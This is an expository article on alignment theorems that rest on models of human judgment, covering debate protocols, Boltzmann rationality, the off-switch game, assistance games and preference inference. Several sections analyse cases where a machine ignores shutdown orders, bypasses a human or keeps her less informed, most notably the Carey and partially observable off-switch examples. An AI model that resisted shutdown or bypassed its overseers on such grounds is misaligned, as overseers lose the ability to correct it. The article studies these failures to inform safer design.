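# Alignment guarantees that depend on a model of human judgment

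## What it means for a guarantee to depend on human judgment

Alignment research tries to make AI systems do what the people who build and use them intend. Much of the field is experimental, but part of it consists of theorems. Researchers describe a training method or a way of supervising a system mathematically, and prove that its results will be safe or correct under stated conditions. Very often one of those conditions concerns a person who answers questions, compares outputs or shows how a task is done, and the proof has to represent that person with a mathematical object. Theorems that look alike can use quite different objects, and so make quite different assumptions about the person.

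*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) uses the example of a language model that drafts contracts to motivate supervising AI with little human effort. Misplaced commas in laws and contracts have cost companies and governments millions of dollars, so every passage has to be right, but having an expert read a whole contract to produce one training label is far too expensive. Suppose a contract has 400 clauses and a single bad one makes it unacceptable. A procedure picks a few clauses for a lawyer to read, then approves the contract or sends it back. The desired guarantee is that an approved contract is acceptable.

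### One guarantee in three forms

Let H stand for the lawyer. The guarantee can open in three ways:

- **For one specified model:** if H makes mistakes exactly as a given formula describes, then an approved contract is acceptable, except with a small stated probability.
- **For every lawyer in a restricted class:** if H has a certain property, such as a cap on how often she errs, then an approved contract is acceptable, except with a probability that depends on the cap.
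- **For every lawyer whatever:** however H answers, an approved contract is one that H herself would have passed.

Weaker assumptions about the human lead to a weaker guarantee. Suppose a procedure has already found the one suspicious clause in a contract. It shows the clause to a lawyer on three days of the same week and approves the contract if she never objects. Suppose also that the clause is bad. If the model assumes that she overlooks it with probability 1/10 at each reading, independently, then all three readings fail with probability 1/1000. If the model keeps the cap of 1/10 per reading but drops independence, it also allows a lawyer who misunderstands the clause one week in ten, for the whole week. Her three readings fail together, so no bound better than 1/10 holds. If the model allows every possible lawyer, it includes one who never objects to anything, and no bound below 1 holds.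 The procedure still approves the contract only if the lawyer raised no objection in three readings, but this no longer guarantees anything about whether the contract is acceptable.

A theorem about a class has to hold for its worst member, so enlarging the class can weaken the conclusion but never strengthen it. Suppose a clause is harmless under one legal system and ruinous under another, and a lawyer gives the same answers about it in both. A procedure that learns about the clause only through her answers returns the same verdict in both systems, so it is wrong in one of them. A guarantee that holds for every lawyer can therefore only be about the lawyer's answers and what follows from them.

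Published work takes all three positions. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way of tuning language models on people's comparisons of outputs, assumes one fixed formula for how people choose (Horter, Markham and colleagues, *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, 2026). In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) prove error bounds for any reviewer whose chance of getting a check wrong stays below a figure that the theorem's user must supply. The simplest theorems of Brown-Cohen and colleagues hold for any function from questions to yes-or-no answers.

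The three forms also differ in how easy they are to check. Nobody follows a formula exactly, so a fixed model is almost certainly wrong in detail, and the important question is how much damage the inaccuracy does. One could try to measure whether a cap on an error rate holds, provided that somebody else knows the right answers. The universal form leaves hardly anything to measure.

### Four places for the person

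The assumptions the proof needs also depend on the lawyer's role in it. She may be a *judge of answers*. Zhang and colleagues study a person who questions a language model about a claim and carries out small checks on its replies. The person can get a check wrong, and neither party can consult the map v that determines whether the claim is true. Zhang and colleagues call a review (δ, γ)-certified if it accepts a false claim with probability at most δ and accepts a true claim from an honest model with probability at least 1 − γ. Both bounds are meaningful only because the claim's truth doesn't depend on the reviewer's judgment.

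She may instead be a *source of evidence about preferences*. A program observes what she does and infers what she wants, without asking her whether the contract is right. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats many kinds of behaviour as a choice among options that is approximately best for a hidden reward function, which assigns a number to each outcome. Comparing two outputs is such a choice, and so is switching a robot off. Because the person could have done nothing, the robot should conclude that she prefers it to stop rather than continue. She has the same role in assistance games, where person and machine share a reward that only the person knows. A mistake here means that the machine acts against her preferences, which is harder to detect than a wrong answer because nobody has a list of her preferences to check against.

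When the lawyer serves as a *source of actions to imitate*, the system reproduces her behaviour without inferring a reward function from it. A drafting program of this kind would write a clause only when it predicts that she would write it. Any guarantee is then that the system does nothing she would not have done, which is reassuring to the extent that she is careful. The same demonstration can instead be treated as a clue to what the person values, as Jeon and colleagues do.

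Finally, the human's judgment may *define what counts as correct*. Brown-Cohen and colleagues write of their contract that "correctness is defined by human judgement", and Zhang and colleagues point out how much this differs from their own setting. In the formal analyses of debate, and in the related protocols of *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026), the task is a computation that occasionally queries a person's judgment, which is correct by stipulation. Informal accounts of debate call the human the judge, but in the theorems the judge is a short program that queries the human.

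### The Boltzmann-rational model

A human model, in the sense used from here on, is a mathematical description of how a person chooses or answers that serves as an assumption in a theorem. By far the most common one in work on preferences is the Boltzmann-rational model. It makes the probability of choosing an option c grow exponentially with the option's value r(c):

P(c) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′)), where the sum runs over all the options c′ on offer.

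The number β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. With two options A and B the formula reduces to

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · (r(A) − r(B)))).

Suppose the lawyer compares two drafts of a clause, and draft A is worth 2 to her and draft B is worth 1. With β = 1, she picks A with probability 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73. With β = 3, the probability is about 0.95. At β = 0 she picks at random, and as β grows without limit, the probability that she picks A approaches 1. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that the version commonly used for pairwise comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model, is the case β = 1. The survey adds that choices alone do not reveal β. The probabilities depend only on the product of β and the difference in value, so a lawyer with β = 3 and a difference of 1 behaves exactly like one with β = 1 and a difference of 3.

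Jeon and colleagues derive the Boltzmann formula by assuming we know only that a person's choices are, on average, within some distance ε of the best available. The formula is the distribution that adds the least information beyond that assumption, and a larger ε gives a smaller β. This is a good reason to use the formula when we know nothing else about how the person chooses, but it is not evidence that people choose this way.

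Misspecification is a difference between the human model that a proof or algorithm assumes and how people behave. For any β above zero, the Boltzmann model predicts that people will choose the better of two options more often than the worse one, so it can account for careless errors but not for a mistake that most people make in the same direction. Horter and colleagues illustrate such mistakes with the Linda problem, from the psychology of judgment. People read a description of a politically engaged philosophy graduate and judge whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most choose the second, which cannot be more probable because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

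Suppose the lawyer has a weakness of this sort and picks the worse draft B in 80% of comparisons because its wording is familiar. An algorithm that assumes β = 1 infers that B's value is higher by ln(0.8/0.2), about 1.39. Further comparisons make the algorithm more certain of this mistaken conclusion. The model can also be wrong about which options the person had. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) includes extreme cases in which the robot mistakes the person's choice for the option that is worst under the true reward, and so learns the opposite of what she wants.

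### Provers, verifiers and oracles

Results that treat the person as the standard of correctness mostly borrow their vocabulary from interactive proofs, a branch of complexity theory. An interactive proof is a conversation in which a powerful but untrusted *prover* tries to convince a weak *verifier* that a statement is true. Here the prover is the AI system that vouches for the contract. The protocol has *completeness* if a prover can convince the verifier of true statements, and *soundness* if no prover can convince it of a false one except with small probability. A debate has two provers, A arguing for the statement and B against it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues fix two numbers, c above one half and s below it. If the statement is true, an honest A wins with probability at least c against every possible opponent. If it is false and B is honest, no A wins with probability above s.

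The amount of checking needed for soundness depends on the task. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an organiser who checks a conference schedule against one of its J requirements, picked at random. If the schedule contains a conflict, she finds it with probability at least 1/J. If one of the contract's 400 clauses is bad, the lawyer has a 1/400 chance of finding it by reading one clause at random, and she would have to read 380 to reach 95%. Spot checks therefore save her almost no reading when one flaw is enough to spoil the whole. The debate theorems build on the idea that a second prover with a reason to find the flaw can name the clause, so that she has to read only that one.

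These guarantees model the lawyer herself as an *oracle*. In complexity theory, an oracle is a box that answers any question in one step and whose workings can't be inspected. The human oracle H represents the person as a function that assigns each question an answer, or a probability distribution over answers. According to *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), all earlier theoretical work on debate models human judgment this way. Brown-Cohen and colleagues let both the provers and the verifier query the oracle. When a prover queries it, an AI system is predicting what a person would say. Only the verifier's queries take human time, because a real person has to answer them.

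"Every human whatever" is a slight exaggeration, because a function gives the same answer, or the same distribution of answers, each time it gets the same question. In the version with random answers, Brown-Cohen and colleagues also assume that each reply is independent of the others. A lawyer who tires over the afternoon, or whose reading of clause 29 changes how she reads clause 30, fits these assumptions only if the question includes everything that influences her.

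### What the full procedure would return, and what is true

The verifier machine M is the full procedure we would like to run, including all its questions to the human H, but it would take too much work in practice. In the contract example, M submits each of the 400 clauses to the lawyer and approves the contract if she passes them all. M(H) is the answer M gives when H is this particular lawyer. A debate theorem typically shows that a much less demanding protocol, with only one or a few questions to H, returns the same answer as M(H).

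Now suppose clause 212 limits only the supplier's liability, but the lawyer always reads it as limiting the client's too. M(H) approves the contract, and the protocol quickly does the same. An honest opponent may point to clause 212, but the lawyer finds nothing wrong with it and the opponent loses. Completeness and soundness still hold because they are defined in terms of M(H), even though the client signs a bad contract.

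If she had overlooked the clause at random one time in ten, M could have caught the error by asking her again. But she would repeat a fixed misreading, so M would have to ask a different question, perhaps how much the client must pay if it loses the supplier's data, and detect that her answer is inconsistent with her reading of the clause. Chen and colleagues suggest rephrasing a question, or asking several people and taking the majority answer. A majority vote helps if the misreading is hers alone, but not if the whole profession shares it.

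A guarantee about truth therefore needs two statements. The first is that the protocol's verdict equals M(H), a mathematical claim that can hold for every H. The second is that M(H) is true, which depends on actual lawyers and the design of M, so a theorem about arbitrary oracles cannot establish it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues concede that the verifier's oracle is likely to be flawed in practice, and they leave debate with an oracle that errs on some questions as an open problem. For some tasks, there is hardly any gap between M(H) and the truth. Whether a covering letter sounds courteous may depend only on what suitable readers would say about it, in which case M(H) is as much as anyone could want. Contracts fall somewhere in between, since their meaning also ultimately depends on a human judge, but a different person from the one who reviewed the draft.

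### Why formal proof makes the question unavoidable

A theorem prover such as Lean is a program that checks every step of a proof mechanically, and it accepts no term that lacks a definition. Such checking is attractive for alignment, and the essay *Can we safely automate alignment research* is especially optimistic about handing over to AI systems the kinds of research that people can evaluate by experiment and by formal methods. But nobody has a formal definition of human judgment. A proof can use a formula such as Boltzmann's in its place, but then the proof is about the formula. It can also add a premise about error rates, or let H, the function that stands for human judgment, be any function at all, and reach a weaker conclusion. Lean can check any of these proofs, but it cannot check whether H resembles a real person's judgment. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk for the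 research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker objects that proofs about a model of the world only move the problem, since someone must still show that the model matches reality. The same objection applies to models of people, but it has less force against a proof that holds for every H, because such a proof contains no description of a person that could be wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues took this approach when they wrote their theorem on randomly varying judgments in Lean, where the person appears in the code only as an oracle that the computation may query.

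## Proofs that assume a particular model of the human

The best-known theorems about machines that serve a person's preferences assume one rule for how the person acts and derive the machine's behaviour from it. Often the rule is that the person always chooses what is best for them. The proofs are short and the conclusions are strong. One conclusion, for example, is that a machine will let the person switch it off. It is also fairly easy to calculate what happens when the rule is false.

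### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define assistance games formally. Human and machine share one reward function, and a game consists of:

- a set of world states s, and a set of actions for each player;
- a rule T(s′ | s, a_H, a_R) for the probability of the next state, given the human's action a_H and the machine's action a_R (R for robot);
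- a set Θ of possible preferences and a reward function r(s, a_H, a_R; θ), where θ is the member of Θ that describes this human;
- a distribution P₀ over starting states and preferences, which both players know, and a discount factor γ that gives later rewards less weight.

Only the human learns θ. In every round, both players see the state, act, and see what the other did. The human's policy π_H and the machine's policy π_R can both depend on the states and actions so far, but only π_H can also depend on θ. An optimal pair of policies maximizes the expected sum of discounted rewards.

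The definition doesn't restrict π_H, but the machine can learn nothing from the human without some assumption about it. The machine starts with a probability b(θ) for each possible preference. When the human takes action a_H in state s, it updates by Bayes' rule:

b′(θ) ∝ b(θ) · π_H(a_H | s, θ).

The last factor, the human model, is the probability that a person with preferences θ would have acted this way. A designer can use the Boltzmann formula here or assume an expert who always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.

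The main theorem of "Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" (2016) avoids choosing a model of the human by optimising the human's policy along with the machine's. It reduces the search for the best pair of policies to a planning problem for a single decision-maker who cannot see the whole state, which is much easier than the general two-player problem. The decision-maker is an imaginary coordinator who gives both players their policies in advance. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that programming the human like this is "clearly infeasible in reality".

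"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" also shows that a sensible person has reason to violate the expert assumption, which says that she does whatever is best on her own turn. Suppose a paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple 1 − θ, with θ anywhere between 0 and 1. She makes two items while the machine watches, and the machine then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. An expert makes two staples whenever θ is below one half. A machine that assumes she is an expert therefore estimates θ at 0.25 on average after seeing two staples and makes 90 more, for a total value of 92(1 − θ). If she makes one of each instead, the machine infers that θ is exactly one half and makes 50 of each, for a total value of 51. When θ is between 41/92 (about 0.45) and one half, she therefore does better by making one of each, even though two staples would be worth more on her own turn.

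### The off-switch theorem

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applies this framework to a single decision. Suppose the drafting program from the previous section has a contract ready to send. It can send the contract without consulting the lawyer, switch itself off, or show her the contract and wait for her to either let it proceed or switch it off. Let U be the value to her of sending the contract. She knows U, the program has only a probability distribution over it, and switching off is worth 0.

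Sending the contract at once is worth E[U], the average of U over the program's distribution. A rational lawyer lets it go ahead exactly when U is at least 0, so deferring to her is worth E[max(U, 0)]. Since max(U, 0) is never less than U or 0, its average is never less than E[U] or 0. Deferring is therefore never worse than sending at once or switching off. If the program gives some probability to both U > 0 and U < 0, deferring is strictly better, by the smaller of E[max(U, 0)] and E[max(−U, 0)].

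The program defers because the lawyer's decision is free information about U, so it does not need to value the off switch itself. If she pressed the switch at random, deferring would give a mixture of E[U] and 0, which is never better than choosing the larger of the two. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also prove that a program certain of U has reason to defer only if the human is rational.

Now suppose U is +2 with probability 0.6 and −2 with probability 0.4. Sending at once is worth 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, and deferring to a rational lawyer is worth 1.2. Let her err with probability p in either direction, so that she sometimes blocks a good contract and sometimes passes a bad one. Deferring is then worth

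0.6 · (1 − p) · 2 − 0.4 · p · 2 = 1.2 − 2p,

which is more than 0.4 as long as p is below 0.4. But the program doesn't know p. It defers if it believes that p is below 0.4, and this belief can be wrong in two directions.

Suppose the program believes that p is 0.1, but the lawyer is guessing, so p is 0.5. It expects 1.0 from deferring and gets 0.2, which is 0.2 less than it would have got by sending the contract at once. Now suppose it believes that p is 0.45 when the truth is 0.1. It expects 0.3 from deferring, so it sends the contract without asking her and gets 0.4, when deferring would have been worth 1.0. The second loss is three times the first. The second mistake also lets bad contracts go out in 40% of cases rather than 4%, and it is harder to correct, because a program that never asks the lawyer gets no evidence that she is better than it assumed.

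The cutoff of 0.4 depends on the program's confidence. Deferring beats sending if the lawyer's error rate p is below L/(G + L), where G = E[max(U, 0)] is the expected gain from good contracts and L = E[max(−U, 0)] is the expected loss from bad ones. When the stakes are equal, as here, this threshold is the probability that the contract is bad, so a program that is 99% sure of its contract will defer only to a lawyer who it believes errs less than 1% of the time. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes a similar balance, in which a machine has less reason to let a human switch it off if it is too certain of what she wants and knows she is irrational.

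Real errors presumably depend on the stakes, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this with a Boltzmann human who lets the action go ahead with probability π(U) = 1/(1 + exp(−βU)). (Their own β is the inverse of this one, so in their paper zero stands for perfect rationality.) In the example she errs with probability 1/(1 + exp(2β)), which is below 0.4 once β exceeds about 0.2. They prove that if the machine's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², deferring beats the next best option by

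Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · Pr(C).

Here π′(U) is the rate at which her probability of approval rises with U, and C is the event that she overrules the machine's best guess. The first term is large when the machine is uncertain and her decisions follow U closely. The second is the value that would be lost if her interventions were random. For a car that drives a toddler to preschool, the first term is tiny and Δ is negative, which seems right, since nobody would give the toddler an off switch. Designers also can't simply make σ large, because in simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a machine with more uncertainty than its evidence warrants produces less value, and the loss is greater when it has more actions to choose from.

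### Wrong beliefs about what the person wants

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a machine that receives a series of orders and can follow or ignore each one. The paper proves that the best possible machine obeys every order if and only if the human is rational. If she isn't, a machine with an accurate model of her can infer what she wants from her orders and get better results for her by sometimes disobeying. In the long run, this advantage is larger when her orders are worse.

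An accurate model is hard to get, so the paper examines two kinds of error. One is a wrong β. A machine that uses maximum likelihood adopts whichever preferences make her past orders most probable. It takes the same actions whatever β it assumes, because a wrong β only rescales the values it infers, which doesn't change which action is best. A wrong β can change the actions of the machine that would be optimal under a correct model, because β determines how heavily that machine weighs her orders against its prior beliefs. The maximum-likelihood result covers only people who follow the Boltzmann formula for some β, which excludes the lawyer who is drawn to familiar wording.

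The other error concerns what she might want. Milli and colleagues describe each action by a list of features and assume that her reward is a weighted sum of them. In simulations with ten actions, a machine that lacked some of the features she cared about obeyed too little, and could do worse than one that always obeyed. A machine with superfluous features obeyed more than it needed to, but still did better than one that always obeyed. In a small example they give of how missing features can cause disobedience, three actions have the features (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1), and the human orders the middle one. No choice of weights makes that action better than both others, so a machine that infers weights and maximises the resulting reward will never carry out the order, even if the order is to switch off.

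They also propose a test in which the machine obeys for an initial period while it checks how often its own inferences would have led it to the action the human ordered. If the match is poor, it goes on obeying. In simulation, with a trial period of ten orders, this machine did better than the machine without the test when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) reports that researchers disagree about whether it is a feature or a bug that such machines treat a shutdown order as evidence. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) argues that it is a bug. The fault in Carey's games is in the machine's reward function, not its model of the human. A risky action is worth 2 − 52θ to the human, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a safe action is worth 1. In 10% of cases, a programmer's sign error makes the machine maximise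 2 + 52θ instead. The machine then values the risky action at either 2 or 54, so it always prefers it to the safe one. An order to stop can only change the machine's estimate of θ, and no value of θ makes stopping attractive.

When the sign is wrong and θ is 1, the human loses 50. This happens in 5% of cases, which lowers her expected reward by 2.5. She can't gain more than 2 in the other cases, so her expected reward is negative whatever orders she gives. If the programmers instead hard-code the machine to obey shutdown orders, she can order the safe action and then order a shutdown if the machine ignores her, which gives her an expected reward of 0.9. This safeguard also fails if the faulty machine can avoid the states in which the shutdown switch works.

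Carey also gives a counterexample to the trial period. Suppose the machine's world model treats two actions as one, and the machine always performs the worse of the two. While the human keeps ordering the better action, the machine predicts her perfectly and passes the test. Afterwards it performs the worse action forever. If the better action was shutting down, it ignores every later order to shut down.

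The two papers are compatible. Milli and colleagues' proof that obedience sacrifices reward assumes that the machine's beliefs about the reward are right. Those beliefs are wrong in Carey's games and in Milli and colleagues' own simulations with missing features, and the machine can then do worse than one that obeys. Carey chose the numbers to illustrate such failures, so the games don't show how often they would occur. But people want an off switch mainly for when something in the system has gone wrong, which is when the theorem's premises are least likely to hold. Carey therefore asks for a small, separately verified module that shuts the machine down whatever the rest of it computes, and for a machine that has no incentive to remove the module.

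### A rational human who sees less than the machine

In the off-switch theorem the human is rational and also knows U. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, keep her perfectly rational but let each player see only part of the situation. In their main example, a machine has obtained some code that is meant to delete files on a person's computer. She knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the machine doesn't. The machine knows whether the code is of a legacy or a modern type, and she doesn't. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

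| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the machine always asks before running the code. On version 1.0 she expects a payoff of (3 − 5)/2 = −1 and refuses, which yields 0. On version 2.0 she expects (−1 + 5)/2 = 2 and agrees. The average payoff over both versions is 1. If the machine instead runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, and she gives the same answers as before, the average rises to (3 − 1)/4 + 5/4 = 7/4. Garber and colleagues show that this is the only optimal pair of policies. A machine with exactly her goals therefore bypasses a perfectly rational person half the time, and a quarter of the time it runs code that she would have refused if she had known its type.

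"The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game" proves that if the human's observations contain everything relevant in the machine's, some optimal pair of policies has the machine always defer to her. If the reverse holds, some optimal pair has it never defer. Between these extremes, giving the human more information can make the machine defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, letting her see the full version number instead of just its first digit raises the average payoff from 1 to 4/3, but the machine then asks her about only one type of code instead of both.

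If the machine can tell the human everything it has observed, always deferring is optimal again, and the payoff in the file example rises to 2. But a channel that carries only part of this information can reduce deference. The problem also doesn't depend on the human reasoning about why the machine is asking. In the file example, someone who ignored that question would give the same answers, and the machine would still do best to run legacy code without asking her. For people who ignore it, Garber and colleagues also construct a game in which better information for the human lowers the payoff, so a machine could have reason to keep her less informed.

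Anyone relying on the original theorem therefore has to know that the human can see everything relevant that the machine sees. That may be easy to establish for a single contract clause, but it is much harder for a system that reads more documents than any person could. The off switch matters most for systems like that.

### Keeping the human model uncertain

A defender of assistance games can reply that each of these machines assigns too much probability to some assumption. On this view, a well-designed machine would spread probability over many models of the person and many reward functions, and would learn which are right.

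This helps only sometimes in the contract example. The value of deferring, 1.2 − 2p, is linear in p, so only the average of p matters in a single decision. A program that gives equal probability to p = 0.1 and p = 0.45 has an average of 0.275 and defers, which avoids the second of the two mistakes above. A program that gives equal probability to p = 0.1 and p = 0.8 has an average of 0.45 and sends the contract without asking her, even though it is very uncertain about her.

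The defence is stronger if the program can learn over many contracts. If 60% of contracts are good, she rejects a share 0.4 + 0.2p of them, so the program can calculate p from her rejection rate. Suppose she rejects 49%. The program infers that p is 0.45 and that it should stop asking. But she would reject the same share if she erred only 10% of the time and only about 51% of the contracts were good. In that case deferring is worth about 0.8 and sending at once about 0.05. The program can't distinguish these cases from her decisions alone. This is a small example of a general result, that preferences can't be inferred without a model of the person. The program would need other evidence about the quality of the contracts.

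Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest instead studying machine policies that are robust to a whole class of human policies. If every policy in the class errs at most 30% of the time, deferring is worth at least 0.6 in the example, and the program needs no other information about the lawyer. This replaces the fixed human model with a cap on her error rate. However, the cap must be stricter when the program is more confident, and it doesn't address a sign error or information she lacks.

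Milli and colleagues conclude that, until models improve, designers should make machines err on the side of obedience. This is sensible, but it partly gives up on the original idea of getting safety from the machine's incentive to defer. If designers have to build in extra obedience because they don't trust the machine's model, that obedience provides the safety, and the incentive is at best a backup.

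### Regret bounds that prescribe the human's behaviour

In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) specify an algorithm for the human as well as the assistant, so they don't have to guess how she behaves. Earlier methods such as AssistanceZero had performed well in experiments, but nobody had an efficient algorithm that provably learned to play repeated assistance games well.

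In each of T rounds the human sees her current preference θ and acts. The machine sees her action and responds, and both receive a reward between 0 and 1. The benchmark is the best fixed pair of policies in hindsight, one that maps preferences to human actions and one that maps human actions to responses. For a number α between 0 and 1, the assistance regret is

α · (total reward of the best pair) − (total reward obtained).

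They prove that for α = 1 − 1/e, about 0.63, there are efficient algorithms for the human and the machine whose regret grows no faster than T^(3/4), up to logarithmic factors. The shortfall per round shrinks roughly like T^(−1/4), so in the long run the two collect at least 63% of what the best pair would have earned. If the human and the machine agree beforehand on a code that translates sequences of human actions into machine policies, the rate improves to T^(1/2), the best possible up to logarithmic factors.

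The 63% comes from the difficulty of the computation. The number of policy pairs is exponential in the size of the game, which makes it infeasible to try them all. A machine policy amounts to a menu of pairs, each consisting of a human action and the machine's response to it. The human picks the pair that best suits her current preference. Each added pair helps less when the menu already has many. Problems with such diminishing returns have good approximate solutions, and 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, is a familiar limit for them. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can achieve a better factor with regret that grows more slowly than T unless RP = NP, which would mean that fast randomised algorithms exist for a large family of problems widely believed to have none.

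The bound also depends on how many actions the players have. With ten actions each, the leading term is 100 · T^(3/4), even without the logarithm and with the unknown constant set to 1. Since rewards never exceed 1 per round, the bound guarantees nothing until T passes 100 million. That is far more rounds than any one person will have with an assistant, although algorithms often do much better than their bounds.

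The human's algorithm requires her to feed all her earlier preferences into a central planning procedure in every round. The procedure returns a policy for her and one for the machine, and she then plays hers. She must know the complete reward function and both players' possible actions. The planning procedure solves an optimisation problem over fractional policies and rounds the result to an actual policy, using the same random numbers every time so that the plan rarely changes. No one will do this in their head. She could leave it to a computer, but she would then have to enter her preferences in a form the computer can use, and she could give them to the machine in that form instead.

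The theorem requires much less of the machine, which needs only its own possible actions and the reward after each round. But the reward requires more of the person. In the 2016 definition, the machine's policy depends only on states and actions. Here the machine receives a correct number for how well each round went, and in most applications only she could supply it. The theorem also requires the sequence of her preferences to be fixed before play begins, so they may change over time but not in response to what the machine does. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that there are fundamental limits on learning when her preferences can respond to the machine's actions.

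If she follows some other rule that doesn't react to the machine, the machine's algorithm should still learn to respond well to whatever she is doing. But the comparison with the best pair no longer holds, since her rule may be poor.

### One-round assistance with a human who teaches

Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, return to an explicit human model and build it up in levels. The first level is a Boltzmann-rational human who pursues her goal as if she were alone. The second is a machine that interprets her actions on that assumption. The third is a human who anticipates how this machine will respond and picks her action partly to teach it. The machine they propose assumes that the human teaches in this way, in the limit where she is perfectly rational.

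In their example, two players build one of two shapes out of blocks. Two blocks are already in place, and each player adds one more. Shape 1 needs both new blocks at the side, while shape 2 needs one at the side and one on top. A correct block scores 1 and a wrong one scores −1. Suppose the human wants shape 1 and puts her block at the side. A human who ignored the machine would always do this for shape 1, and half the time for shape 2. If the simple machine started with probability b for shape 1, its probability is now 2b/(1 + b). With b = 0.2 this is 1/3, so the machine still considers shape 2 more likely and puts its block on top, which builds the wrong shape. Placing her block on top would not have helped, because only shape 2 has a block there. She therefore cannot get shape 1, however rational the machine assumes she is.

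A teaching human always puts her block at the side for shape 1 and on top for shape 2. A machine that expects this immediately learns which shape she wants, whatever it believed before. Lazarski and Fisac call such a machine corrigible. They prove that this pair of policies, hers and the machine's, is optimal in action-separable games, where every goal has its own signalling actions and signalling does not reduce the reward. The machine is certain of her goal only in the limit of perfect rationality. If the teaching human has β = 3 and the simple machine she has in mind has β = 1, a block at the side raises the probability of shape 1 from 0.2 to only about 0.53.

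Other researchers have objected that such a machine is more sensitive to errors in its human model, since a given user may not be teaching. Lazarski and Fisac reply that the machine responds more to what people do, and so gives them more control over the outcome, whether or not the model is accurate. The block example supports both sides. Take b = 0.2 again, and suppose that people do want shape 1 in 20% of cases. The simple machine always builds shape 2, which earns 1.6 on average with either kind of human. The machine designed for teaching earns 2 with a human who teaches. With one who doesn't, it treats every block at the side as a request for shape 1, so it builds the wrong shape for half of the people who want shape 2 and earns 1.2 on average. It earns more than the simple machine only if more than half of its users teach. Lazarski and Fisac's algorithm checks whether a game is action-separable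 before relying on the theorem, but it doesn't check whether the person fits the human model.

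## Theorems on inferring preferences with a wrong model or none

The machines described so far learn what a person wants by assuming a rule that connects her preferences to her actions, and that rule may be wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that a machine cannot instead infer both the rule and her preferences from her actions alone, however much it observes. Their result concerns inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which means inferring a reward function from behaviour.

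### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by her reward function R and a planner p, which takes a reward function and returns a policy for every state of the world. The planner contains all her foresight, habits and biases, and her behaviour is the policy π = p(R). They make the machine's task of finding R as easy as possible by giving it all of π, including what she would do in situations that never come up.

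Suppose the lawyer compares two drafts of a clause many times and picks draft A in 73% of cases. Under the Boltzmann formula, any β and difference in value whose product is 1 explain this percentage:

| β | Value of A minus value of B | The lawyer this describes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | prefers A and chooses fairly reliably |
| 2 | 0.5 | prefers A by less and chooses more reliably |
| −1 | −1 | prefers B and tends to choose what she likes less |

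A fourth lawyer picks A 73% of the time out of habit, regardless of how much she values each draft. All four lawyers behave identically, so further comparisons would measure the 73% more precisely but would never show which lawyer was making them.

Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem generalises the habit explanation. For any policy π and any reward function R, there is a planner p with p(R) = π, namely the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. Behaviour alone therefore rules out no reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann combine this with an earlier result by Everitt and colleagues on corrupted rewards to show that, whatever the machine does, some reward function that fits her behaviour makes its loss at least half the largest possible loss.

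Other ambiguities in IRL are milder. Doubling every reward changes no decision, and observing a perfectly rational person in enough different environments resolves most of the remaining ambiguity. If we don't know how rational the person is, more environments may not help, because her planner may be irrational in each of them.

### Why a preference for simplicity does not help

A planner that ignores its input looks like a cheat. Scientists often face several explanations that fit the data equally well, and they choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore ask whether the machine could do the same. They measure the complexity of a planner–reward pair by the length of the shortest program that produces it, and find three absurd pairs that are about as simple as any pair can be:

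- a planner that always returns π, with a reward of 0 for everything;
- a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else;
- a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for whatever she does and 0 for anything else.

The first describes a lawyer who wants nothing. The second describes one who wants to do exactly what she does, including her misreadings, and the third describes one who always does what she most dislikes.

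The proof compares program lengths. Running any compatible planner on its reward function produces π, so no compatible pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for π. Each absurd pair is that program plus a few extra lines, so in any reasonable programming language its length is within a small constant of the shortest compatible pair's.

A similar argument applies to the sign of the reward function. Let −p be the planner that reverses the sign of a reward function and then applies p. The pair (−p, −R) produces the same behaviour as (p, R) and needs only two extra minus signs. If the lawyer's behaviour can be sensibly explained by her wanting sound contracts and sometimes misreading a clause, it can be explained almost as simply by her wanting unsound contracts and pursuing them very badly.

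A simplicity prior could still favour the sensible pair, because the small constant allows some difference in length. If the sensible pair were ten bits shorter, a prior that halves a program's probability for each additional bit would favour it by about a thousand to one. But the sensible pair might just as well be the longer one, depending on the programming language, and no observation of the lawyer could change the odds.

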